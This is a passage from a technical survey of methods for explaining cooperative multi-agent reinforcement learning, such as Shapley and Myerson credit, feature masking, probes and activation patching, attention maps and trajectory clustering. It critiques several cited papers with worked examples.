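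Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, examined the same task with three diagnostics that describe each agent's policy instead of its contribution. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads probability over the available actions, update divergence measures how much training changes the policy, and task switching tracks how often the agent uses each action. They concluded that MAPPO had settled on a poor policy early and kept it for more than a million steps, perhaps because the algorithm limits the size of each update. The two explanations are compatible, but both rest on a single training run, and neither study changed the suspected cause to see whether performance improved.

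An even spread of importance is a sign of good cooperation only when the agents have interchangeable jobs. In one battle scenario with several types of unit, the best policy lets some of the marines die early, so their importance should be lower.

### From one action to the rest of the episode

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying a shelf is one step from the goal and will make four more deliveries, each worth 1, before the episode ends. Agent Importance credits it with 1 for the current step. But if the robot paused for one step, it would make the same deliveries slightly later.

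Counterfactual action replacement measures the effect of that pause. It changes the agent's current action from $a_i$ to an alternative $a_i'$, keeps the teammates' current actions $a_{-i}$ the same, and lets everyone follow their trained policies afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) - Q^\pi\bigl(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\bigr)$$

If the pause delays all the robot's deliveries by one step and affects nobody else, the loss with a discount factor of 0.99 is 1 per cent of their discounted value. An investigator can estimate the two Q-values by simulating both versions from the same state, or read them from a trained critic. The critic is quicker but may be inaccurate for actions the team rarely takes. The alternative can be idling, a random action or an average over all the agent's actions, and the choice affects the result, as it does with Shapley values. This measure shows whether an action mattered, but not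 what in the observation led to it. Like every leave-one-out comparison, it can also credit more than one agent with the same result. If a crate falls when either carrier lets go, each carrier gets credit for the whole crate.

Ruggeri and colleagues keep the replacement in place until the episode ends and average over coalitions. In the warehouse example, if the robots work independently, the robot's value from the current state is 5, because idling until the end would lose all five deliveries. The results of 1, a few hundredths and 5 are correct answers to different questions.

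The longer comparison requires more computation. For a 200-step chase with three predators, estimating every agent's value at every step takes 1,200 rollouts, even with only one sampled coalition per value. If no simulator is available for these rollouts, Ruggeri and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment, but they did not test this.

They also average the local values over all the steps of many episodes to get a global value for each agent. In a test with three antennas serving 4, 8 and 16 users, these global values closely matched the antennas' shares of the users, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997. But the average is not quite the global Shapley value they define, which is based on the return from the start of an episode. A reward at step 20 counts towards the local values at every step up to then, while a reward at the first step counts only once, so the average gives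 more weight to agents that contribute late. Averaging only the values at the starting states would match the definition exactly. Ruggeri and colleagues mention this option but leave it for future work.

### Myerson values

All these measures let any group of agents cooperate. Myerson values, which the economist Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, add a graph that shows which agents can work together directly. The calculation has three steps:

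1. For each coalition, split its members into connected groups, using only links between members of the coalition.
2. Replace the coalition's value by the sum of the values of those groups.
3. Calculate Shapley values from the new numbers.

Suppose the two carriers can communicate only through the scout, so the graph has links A–C and C–B. Without the scout, A and B are separate groups that each earn nothing, so $v(AB)$ falls from 6 to 0. The other coalitions keep their values. The carriers' values drop from 4 to 3 each, and the scout's rises from 2 to 4. The scout now ranks first because it gets credit for connecting the carriers.

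A sparse graph also reduces computation, because only connected coalitions need simulating. Ten agents in a line have 55 connected coalitions out of 1,023 non-empty coalitions.

The result depends on the graph being right and on separate groups having no effect on each other. Traffic junctions have a natural graph, the road network, but a queue can still spread through a junction whose controller is absent. Predators that coordinate by watching each other have no fixed graph. If A and B earn 6 together without the scout in simulation, setting their value to 0 contradicts the evidence. The sum in step 2 also assumes that a team with every agent absent earns nothing. If it earns something, the analyst must first subtract that amount from every coalition's value, or the sum will count it once for each group in the coalition.

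### MACIE

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes learning a causal model from recorded episodes and using it to predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The method replaces one agent's actions with random ones for a whole episode, repeats this five times, and subtracts the average outcome from the real one. This is a leave-one-out score with a random substitute. Shapley values are an optional later step.

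MACIE also tries to measure something that Shapley values leave out, namely whether two agents need each other. Its synergy score for agents $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sigma_{ij} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i,j\}) - \ell_i - \ell_j$$

Weinberg interprets a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. With leave-one-out scores, the signs are the wrong way round. For the two carriers, who cannot lift a crate alone, the score is $10 - 1 - 9 - 9 = -9$. For two interchangeable robots that can each do the whole job, it is $1 - 0 - 0 - 0 = 1$. Using Shapley values in place of $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ doesn't solve the problem, because in a team of two the score is then always zero. Reversing the sign of the original formula does work:

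$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\})$$

This gives 9 for the carriers, −1 for the interchangeable robots and 0 for the independent robots, which work in separate rooms. It is a useful addition to Shapley values, which are the same for the carriers and the independent robots.

A similar problem affects MACIE's index of team synergy, which is the team's return minus the sum of what each agent earns alone, divided by the larger of the two. Weinberg reports positive values of 0.461 in cooperative navigation and 0.335 in traffic control as evidence of teamwork. But the average returns in these environments were negative (−73.4 and −4.5), and when a team's return is negative, the index can be positive only if the team did worse than the sum of the individual returns. The agents' own scores are consistent with this. All six were negative, which means that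 replacing any one agent's actions with random ones would have improved the result.

The experiments are too limited to support the method. They covered 90 short episodes with two or three agents. The agents followed simple greedy rules instead of policies trained by reinforcement learning. The reported speed of 0.79 seconds per environment is no evidence that the method scales, and the running times of the methods it was compared with are estimates from other publications. The Shapley step sampled 12 to 15 coalitions to save time, although two agents have only four possible coalitions and three agents have only eight.

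### Influence on teammates' decisions

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes Intended Cooperation Values for analysts who have the trained policies and some recordings but no reward signal. These values measure how an agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do. "Instrumental" in the title refers to the idea that certain conditions, such as having many options, help an agent with almost any goal. The paper argues that being certain about what to do can be more useful than having more options.

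For each recorded time step, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Put the agents in a random order and process their actions one at a time.
2. When agent $i$'s turn comes, update its part of the state and leave everyone else's unchanged.
3. Give the state before and after this update to the policy networks of the agents that come later in the order.
4. Measure how much their action probabilities changed, and credit the change to agent $i$.

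Averaging over time steps and orders gives the agent's value. The main measure of change is certainty, defined as the highest possible entropy minus the entropy of the teammate's policy. With five actions, a teammate that is equally likely to choose any of them has a certainty of 0. If agent $i$'s move leads the teammate to choose one action with probability 0.9 and the others with 0.025 each, the teammate's certainty rises to about 1.65 bits, and agent $i$ receives credit for that increase. Another version measures consensus, which is how similarly two agents would act in the same position.

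In a foraging task where all the agents had to surround an apple and load it together, certainty was a reasonable guide to success. When one agent moved into the position below the apple, its teammates became more certain about where to go, and the critics' estimates of the return rose. Over 500 episodes, the agents generally increased their teammates' certainty and their expected return.

In predator-prey, a prey became more certain what to do as a predator approached, because it had to flee, but its expected return fell. An increase in certainty can therefore mean that another agent has helped or that it has become a threat. In simulated football, certainty only sometimes followed the critic's estimates. The paper acknowledges that interpreting the values takes knowledge of the task.

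The method also assumes that the policies are probabilistic, that agents can see the full state, and that each action changes only the acting agent's part of it. The last assumption fails when agents push each other or move shared objects. The method averages over orders, as Shapley values do, but it measures influence rather than shares of the return. The analyst has to judge whether that influence was good for the team.

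### Credit for training and credit for explanation

Many algorithms calculate each agent's contribution during training to improve its policy. These numbers have to meet much weaker requirements than explanations do, even though they may look like explanations.

An algorithm can reward agent $i$ with the team's return minus the return the team would have earned with that agent idle. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so any action that raises the difference also raises the team's return. Subtracting another 100 would lower the agent's score by 100 without changing its best action. Training depends only on how an agent's own actions compare, but an explanation that ranks agents or divides the return among them also depends on the size of the scores.

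Ruggeri and colleagues found one algorithm's learned Shapley values to be little better than random numbers, and training credit has other problems as an explanation. The algorithm estimates discounted returns, whereas people usually judge a team by its undiscounted return. Its estimates also depend on how well training went, so they are least reliable for the badly trained teams that most need explaining.

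A recent example comes from teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for a planner that divides a question into subtasks and workers that solve them with search tools. One language model plays all the roles. The outcome $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the credit of worker $m$ in an attempt $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

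where $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the same attempt with the worker's part masked out. The paper describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value. It is a leave-one-out difference, because it compares the full team with only one smaller coalition. The two measures agree when the workers' contributions simply add up, but answering a question often requires combining facts. If two workers each find one of two necessary facts, both receive 1, for a total of 2. If both find the same sufficient fact, both receive 0, although one of them was needed. The masking also leaves the other agents' work unchanged, so it ignores the possibility that they would have noticed the gap and filled it.

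The planner's credit is a constant multiplied by the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. It does not compare the outcome with and without the planner. When two workers duplicate each other, the planner gets no credit from this term even if the answer is right. The term also does not penalise the planner for assigning a subtask to a worker that spoils the answer.

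SHARP then adds a shared reward for a correct answer and a reward for valid tool calls. It subtracts each agent's average over several attempts at the same question from that agent's total, and divides the result by the standard deviation. The final number measures how well an agent did relative to its own average, so it cannot show which agent contributed most.

SHARP's benchmark results are still evidence that its combined rewards guide learning well. Its average score across four question-answering benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the strongest rival, which trains the agents on a shared outcome. An analyst could use the unprocessed worker credits to explain which worker a finished team depends on, provided they treat the credits as leave-one-out scores and check for duplicated work before concluding that a worker with zero credit is unnecessary.

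## Explaining one agent's action from its observations and its network

The same Shapley formula can explain why a predator turned left at step 8 if the players are the features of the predator's observation, such as its speed, the distance to the prey and the position of each teammate. A coalition is a set of features whose values are known, and the payout is a number that describes the predator's decision. The teammates' policies stay fixed, so they count as part of the environment.

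*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines three numbers that could serve as the payout. Its framework, SVERL, was developed for a single agent that sees the full state. For a member of a team, $s$ in the formulas below stands for whatever that agent observes, including any memory its policy uses.

### The action, the return and the value estimate

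To explain an action $a$, SVERL asks how likely the agent would be to choose it if it knew only the features in a coalition $C$:

$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

This is the policy's probability of choosing $a$, averaged over all the situations that match $s$ on the known features and weighted by how often the agent meets each one while following its policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other function of the known features approximates the original action probabilities with lower mean squared error.

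When the return is being explained, the agent acts on this partial information in situation $s$ and on full information everywhere else. The payout is the expected return from acting this way. Hiding a feature can change this payout only by changing what the agent does in $s$.

The value estimate $\hat{v}(s)$ predicts the return from state $s$ and may come from a critic or an outside observer. For a set of features $C$, the Shapley calculation uses $\mathbb{E}[\hat{v}(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$, the average prediction over states that match $s$ on those features. The agent's behaviour stays fixed throughout.

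Their example of a car at two junctions shows how much the three explanations can differ. The car follows a road sign at each junction that gives a direction and a distance (right and 10 miles at the first, left and 2 miles at the second). Each turn gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives 10. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

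| Junction | Quantity explained | Both features known | Neither known | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Value estimate | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
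| Second | Value estimate | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the direction on the sign correctly receives different credit for the car's action, its return and its value estimate. The sign points right, which makes the car more likely to turn right. The sign's direction has no effect on the return, because a left turn would have done just as well. It lowers the value estimate, because a sign pointing right means the car still has two turns to make.

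Explaining the value estimate can miss the reason for an action completely. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position. Beechey and colleagues examined a position where the agent had to block the opponent's line or lose. All nine squares received zero credit for the value estimate, because no square helps to predict a result that never varies. The opponent's two marks, which made the block necessary, received the most credit for the return.

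Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function. When agents work in a team, applying SHAP to a critic such as MADDPG's can assign some of the credit to teammates' observations that the acting agent never saw.

Value estimates are more relevant when the agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, as in value decomposition networks. Even then, a feature that raises every action's Q-value equally receives credit without influencing the choice. Explaining the difference in Q-value between the chosen action and the next best one avoids this.

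With SVERL's way of hiding features, each feature's local credit for an action averages exactly zero over the situations that the agent meets, so these averages cannot rank the features globally. In the car example, the direction adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second. To rank the features, an analyst has to average the absolute values of the credits or choose a narrower set of situations.

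### What to put in place of a hidden feature

Suppose a robot pushes a box exactly when it sees a teammate beside it. The robot also receives a "ready" message, which its policy ignores. The teammate and the message are always present together, which happens half the time. The action to explain is a push made when both are present.

SVERL's formula uses conditional masking, which averages over situations that match the known features. Independent masking instead takes the hidden features from one randomly chosen situation, whether or not that situation matches the known features. The table shows the probability that the robot pushes under each coalition, and the resulting credits.

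| Features known | Independent masking | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teammate only | 1 | 1 |
| Message only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for teammate** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Credit for message** | 0 | 0.25 |

The results differ only when the message alone is known. Under conditional masking, the message implies that the teammate is there, so the robot pushes. The message then contributes 0.5 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.25 even though the policy ignores it.

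Independent masking correctly gives the message an attribution of zero. It does this by running the policy on observations that never occur, namely a message without a teammate and a teammate without a message. This is harmless here because we know the robot's rule, but a neural network was not trained on such observations, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

Three robots behave identically in every episode, but the first pushes when it sees the teammate, the second when it receives the message, and the third only when both are present. For all three, conditional masking credits the teammate and the message with 0.25 each. Independent masking gives the teammate 0.5 and the message 0 for the first robot, the reverse for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. These differences come entirely from how the robots would respond to observations they never receive.

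Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional masking. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation, and that neural networks usually make some use of every input, so few features should receive a value of exactly zero. Others have defended independent masking because it never credits an input that the model doesn't use. For a team, the choice depends on the purpose. Finding out what happens when the radio fails requires independent masking, because the failure would produce observations that don't occur in normal play. Conditional masking is better for finding out which information is associated with the robot's actions in normal play.

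Replacing hidden features with a fixed number, such as zero, is simpler but worse. If the feature is a teammate's relative position, zero means that the teammate is standing on the same spot as the agent.

Cooperation makes overlapping features common. Agents that train together develop conventions, so a teammate's position, message and next move may all follow from the same event. Three predators that close in on a prey from different sides keep a formation, so the positions of two are a good guide to the position of the third. Messages often describe things the receiver can partly see. As a team becomes better coordinated, its members' observations are likely to overlap more, and the choice of masking matters more.

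Conditional credits also depend on the teammates' policies. If a new teammate sends the "ready" message at random half the time, the robot's credits change from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5 and 0, even though its network has not changed.

### Cost and stability

An exact SVERL explanation needs an average over the state space for each of the $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. Beechey and colleagues reached the practical limit on a small version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states. In the particle worlds, positions are continuous, so hardly any two observations match exactly, and the analyst has to learn the conditional averages from data.

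Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks to do this work. Their method, FastSVERL, explains an action as follows:

1. Record the states that the agent visits.
2. Train one network to predict the agent's action probabilities from states in which random features are hidden. It can't recover the hidden values, so it learns the conditional average.
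3. Train another network to output a credit for each feature, so that the credits in any coalition add up as closely as possible to the change that the coalition makes in the prediction from step 2.
4. Divide any remainder equally among the features, so that the credits add up to the full change.

After training, explaining a new decision takes a single pass through the second network. In a code-breaking game with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values were available, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 in a probability corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large relative to the credits of 0.25 in the examples above. Errors also accumulated, so networks that learned from another network's approximations were less accurate than those that learned from exact values.

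In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and up to about 280 billion states, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million. These numbers did not grow with the size of the game and varied little between runs. But nobody can calculate the exact credits at that scale. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training loss shows only that the second network explains the first one well, and the first may be wrong.

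They also tested a shortcut that replaces the first network with one randomly sampled matching state. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

The explanations were unstable while the agent was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the agent's return improved, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. These experiments involved single agents. In a team, the explanations could go out of date even after the explained agent stops learning, because a change in any teammate's policy changes which observations occur together.

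An action can be explained without averages by finding the smallest change to the state that alters it. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from the observed state and checks every state one step away, then two steps, and so on, moving outward only through states where the agent's action stays the same. The search returns the connected region where the action holds and the nearest states where it changes.

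In a test on a simulated taxi, the trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger held in only 3 states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi by one cell changed the action. In another case, the decision to drive south held across 125 states. The small set of states was right for the pickup, which is valid in only one place, and the large set was right for ordinary driving, so the size of the set has no fixed meaning.

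For the box-pushing robot, the search would find that removing the teammate changes the action and removing the message does not. The search queries the policy directly, so its answer is exact, at least for deterministic policies with discrete features. However, the altered states may never occur in play, an objection that also applies to independent masking. Elashkin and Grumberg tested only single agents.

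### Relevance propagation and attention

The methods above need only a network's inputs and outputs. Poupart and colleagues recommend also examining its internal calculations, because tools for this already exist for image and language models. They suggest comparing which inputs different agents respond to, tracing each agent's contribution with less computation than Shapley values require, and adjusting internal signals to make a swarm more cooperative. Evidence for these ideas has to come from other work.

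Relevance propagation starts from an action's score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation* (2022) gives the usual rule. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and connects to neuron $k$ in the next layer with weight $w_{jk}$, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_{i} a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

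Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each one contributed. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose an action's score is 6, with 4 coming from one hidden neuron and 2 from another. The first neuron receives equal inputs from the teammate's presence and the "ready" message, so we credit 2 to each. The second responds only to the teammate's presence, so we credit its 2 entirely to the teammate. The totals are 4 for the teammate and 2 for the message.

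Layer-wise relevance propagation takes one backward pass and never runs the network on an invented observation. But the result can be unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron, their sum is only 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ they receive 50 times and −49 times the neuron's relevance. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces the problem but leaves some relevance unassigned. As with Q-values, a feature that raises every action's score equally still receives relevance.

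When agents exchange messages through a network, relevance can in principle be traced back through the messages to the teammates' observations. The 2022 rule already covers networks that combine a graph with memory. Tracing relevance this way would show which teammates influenced an action's score, but not how much they contributed to the return.

Attention maps are easier to obtain because some policies already compute them. In a graph attention network, agent $i$ combines its teammates' messages using weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and an attention map displays those weights. A large weight does not guarantee a large influence, because the size of the message also matters. A message of size 0.1 with a weight of 0.6 contributes 0.06, while a message of size 2 with a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.4.

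Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested attention maps on trained teams of three to five agents. The tasks were reaching separate goals without sensing one another, passing through a gap in a wall, and searching for a landmark. The researchers compared the maps with GNNExplainer and GraphMask, two methods that search for the most important communication links. They scored each explanation by delta fidelity, which is the change in the agents' outputs when the highlighted links are removed minus the change when only those links are kept. For a good explanation, the first change is large and the second is very small.

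With ordinary training, GNNExplainer scored highest, followed by attention and then GraphMask. Kailas and colleagues then added a training penalty that pushes each agent to concentrate its attention on fewer teammates. With it, attention maps scored best across all the tasks. Success rates fell by at most 5 percentage points and sometimes rose, but teams of four took longer on average to find the landmark (135 steps instead of 95, with wide variation).

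Part of the improvement may come from how the score works. If each of three agents spreads its attention evenly, the map keeps a third of every link and its complement keeps two thirds, so the complement resembles the original network more closely than the explanation does. Concentrated attention avoids this problem. The penalty also changes the policy, so it can help when designing a team that has yet to be trained, but not when explaining an existing one.

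### Whether the agent uses what it represents

A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. If it predicts accurately, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) probed agents trained to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. One agent learned while its partners followed fixed policies. The partners differed in how fast they did each of two jobs, and the learning agent could decide which job its partner did. Training did not reward it for estimating a partner's speed.

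At the start of an episode, probes of the agent's memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than a baseline trained on random data. The probes became more accurate as the two cooks worked together. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much lower for agents that had trained without control over the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model a partner when they can influence the partner's actions.

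Alternatively, an agent that assigns jobs may simply have more information about its partner's speeds in its observations, because it can watch the partner try both jobs. Training a probe on the raw observations would help to test this. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this check on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, to make sure that the agent represents its future moves, rather than the probe computing them.

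A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *SkyNet* (2026) reports probes of agents in a card game, based on 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The best agent's activations explained about 17 per cent of the variance in the total of an opponent's hidden cards, and a baseline agent's explained none. The paper concludes that the baseline discards this information entirely, but a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since even a perfect player can't deduce every hidden card.

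Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the information affects the agent's decisions. A probe could detect the "ready" message in the box-pushing robot's network even if the network discarded the message at the first layer, because the robot's view of its teammate also reveals whether the message arrived. Conditional masking has the same problem when features overlap.

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, they record the activations in one situation and insert them while the network processes another. An investigator could record the Overcooked agent's memory when its partner serves quickly, insert it during an episode with a partner who serves slowly, and see whether the agent now assigns that partner to serving. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations,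 typically the difference between their averages in two kinds of situation.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example of information that is present in a network but does not control its output. Probes could read perfectly whose turn it was from the activations of a language model trained by reinforcement learning on a board game with players X and O. The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for X's turns and for O's turns, and added multiples of it at six layers. This direction did not by itself drive the model's moves, and patching between 100 pairs of nearly identical boards supported this conclusion. The model could still use information about the turn in some other form.

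With several agents, the test has to continue beyond the changed decision. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models playing games with one another, notes that a changed action also changes the history the other agents respond to. After removing a direction from the activations, its experiments therefore let the rest of the game play out again. If a predator's patched network makes it turn right, its teammates may close the gap it leaves, and the team may still catch the prey. Holding the teammates' recorded moves fixed would make the changed signal look more important to the team than it was.

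In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues design the network to make this kind of test easier. Each agent's action depends on a set of concepts that people can understand, so an investigator can overwrite one, such as a teammate's position, and observe the effect on the team. In their experiments, overwriting concepts showed whether agents had learned to coordinate, including in environments that didn't require it, and helped identify lazy agents. The teams performed as well as those with standard networks, which is evidence against the claim by Poupart and colleagues that built-in interpretability often reduces performance. But the concepts must be built into the network before training, so the method cannot explain a team already trained with ordinary networks.

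## Grouping and summarising what the team does

A thousand 200-step episodes with three predators contain 600,000 individual actions. Nobody can read a log of that size, but a program can sort it into groups of similar behaviour or condense it into a short description. These methods need only recordings, so most of them work without access to the networks or the rewards, though they can't describe anything the recordings don't contain.

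### What a clustering depends on

Clustering groups items that are close together. The analyst first decides what counts as an item. A state-action pair records what one agent observed at one step and what it did. These pairs are enough to compare how agents respond, but they lose the order of events. A trajectory keeps the whole episode in order, but a step-by-step comparison makes two identical chases look different if one starts five steps later. A network can instead learn to summarise each trajectory as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Embeddings can avoid this problem, but the distances between them depend on what information the network has learned to keep.

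The usual algorithm, K-means, starts from $k$ centres, often $k$ items picked at random. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. This reduces the sum of squared distances

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ its centre.

Suppose four recorded catches differ in the distance between the predators (1 or 4 metres) and the length of the chase (1 or 2 minutes), and each combination occurs once. With $k=2$, the best grouping separates close predators from spread-out ones, and the sum is 1. If the analyst records time in seconds instead, the durations differ by 60, and the best grouping separates short chases from long ones, even though the behaviour is the same.

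The random start can also change the result. With time in minutes, two of the six possible starting pairs consist of catches with the same spacing. From either pair, K-means separates short chases from long ones, with a sum of 9, and reassigning items can't improve it. Running the algorithm from several starts and keeping the lowest sum fixes this, but the result still depends on the units.

The sum alone isn't enough to choose $k$, because it reaches zero when every item has its own cluster. The elbow method picks the point after which extra clusters reduce the sum only slightly. For the four catches, the lowest sums for one to four clusters are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the elbow is at two. The elbow is rarely this clear in real recordings.

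### K-SHAP: which policy produced which action?

Stock exchanges publish orders without naming the traders. Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, try to recover the strategies behind such orders. The input is a list of state-action pairs with no agent identities, so the analyst can't reconstruct any trader's sequence of actions. The method has three steps:

1. Train one model, the world policy, to imitate all the traders at once by predicting each action from the state. The main experiments use a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees.
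2. For each recorded state, calculate SHAP values, which are the Shapley credits of the state's features for the predicted action.
3. Run K-means on these lists of credits, and treat each cluster as one policy.

The credits help because they are all in the units of the action. If a rising price adds 20 shares to the predicted order and a wide gap between buying and selling prices removes 5, the credits are 20 and −5, whatever units the features had. Credits can also separate identical actions with different causes, such as when one trader buys because the price is rising and another buys because the price is below its estimate of the company's worth.

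However, step 2 uses only the state and the world policy, not the trader's action. Two traders who place opposite orders in the same state therefore get the same credits and fall in the same cluster. Coletta and colleagues acknowledge that identical states are a problem and suggest using several world policies to separate them. Market states with 29 features, recorded to the nanosecond, may rarely repeat. The problem would be more serious in a grid world where agents often have identical views.

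A small test shows how much the state matters. The researchers mixed the actions of two players in the prisoner's dilemma, one that always cooperated and one that always betrayed. The clusters were random when the state was empty and perfect when it included the time step and the opponent's previous action. This is unsurprising if the two players faced each other, because the opponent's last action would reveal which player was acting. In another test, one player always cooperated and the other alternated. With the time step and previous action as the state, 75 per cent of the actions fell in a cluster dominated by their own policy.

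The main tests used a market simulator, so the true strategies were known. Four markets each contained three to six scripted strategies, such as following price trends or trading at random. Two others each contained two traders trained by reinforcement learning, one with a discount factor of 0.99 and the other with 0.01, which meant the second was trained to maximise almost only the next reward. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect clustering and about 0 for a random one. UMAP is an optional step that compresses the credits to two dimensions before clustering.

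| Simulated market | K-SHAP | K-SHAP with UMAP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strategies | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Four strategies | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Five strategies | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Six strategies | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Two trained traders, price bubble | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Two trained traders, cyclical price | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

K-SHAP is clearly better than the methods it was compared with, but its accuracy falls quickly as strategies are added. With three strategies, its purity (the share of items that belong to the most common strategy in their cluster) was 0.77, against 0.53 for the next best method. With six, it was 0.42 against 0.38. Both gaps are smaller than the twofold improvement that Coletta and colleagues claim on all measures.

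The table also shows that UMAP lowered the score in three markets but was essential in the two with trained traders. An analyst without the true labels would therefore not know whether to use it.

The choice of imitation model made an even larger difference. In the market with three strategies, the index was 0.50 with a random forest, 0.48 with XGBoost (which also combines decision trees) and 0.03 with a neural network. Coletta and colleagues found that better predictions of the traders' actions generally led to better clusters. Results also varied between runs, with the score of 0.42 in the price bubble having a standard deviation of 0.20 over 20 runs. Those runs used the true number of strategies, but estimating it with the elbow method lowered accuracy only slightly.

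The researchers then clustered real NASDAQ orders for three stocks over four days in January 2021, with $k=3$. They had no true labels, so they used two indirect scores. The silhouette score measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Utility measures how much the error in predicting orders falls when each cluster has its own network.

K-SHAP's utility was 0.19 to 0.36 and its silhouette score was 0.09 to 0.12. Plain K-means had better silhouette scores (0.21 to 0.24) but no utility. A method that fits $k$ separate policies had higher utility (0.43 to 0.53) but a silhouette score of only 0.01. Coletta and colleagues describe K-SHAP as a good compromise, since each of the other methods directly or indirectly optimises the score on which it does better. Neither score shows that the clusters are trading strategies, though. Sorting the orders by size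 would also raise utility, because each network would have a narrower range of sizes to predict. For one stock, with $k=2$, K-SHAP mostly separated buy orders from sell orders.

The log of a trained team normally records which agent took each action, so there is no need to infer it. K-SHAP might still find agents with similar policies, which could help, for example, in grouping agents to speed up distillation, but its experiments do not test this.

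### Embeddings of the team and of each agent

Clusters of single actions cannot show how agents combine their behaviour over an episode. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) instead summarises each trajectory $\tau$ using MOHBA, a method that learns one list of numbers $z$ for the team's joint behaviour and another, $z^i$, for each agent. MOHBA needs recorded states and actions, but no rewards or policies.

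One part of the model, the encoder, reads the whole trajectory and produces these embeddings. Another part tries to reproduce each agent's actions from the state and that agent's embedding. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the recordings:

$$\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a_t^i \mid s_t, z^i)\;-\;\beta\Bigl[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z^i\mid z)\bigr)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

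The first term is high when the embeddings hold enough information to reproduce the actions. The two penalties use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first penalty keeps each agent's embedding predictable from the team's, which links the agent and team levels. The second keeps the team embeddings close to a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of both.

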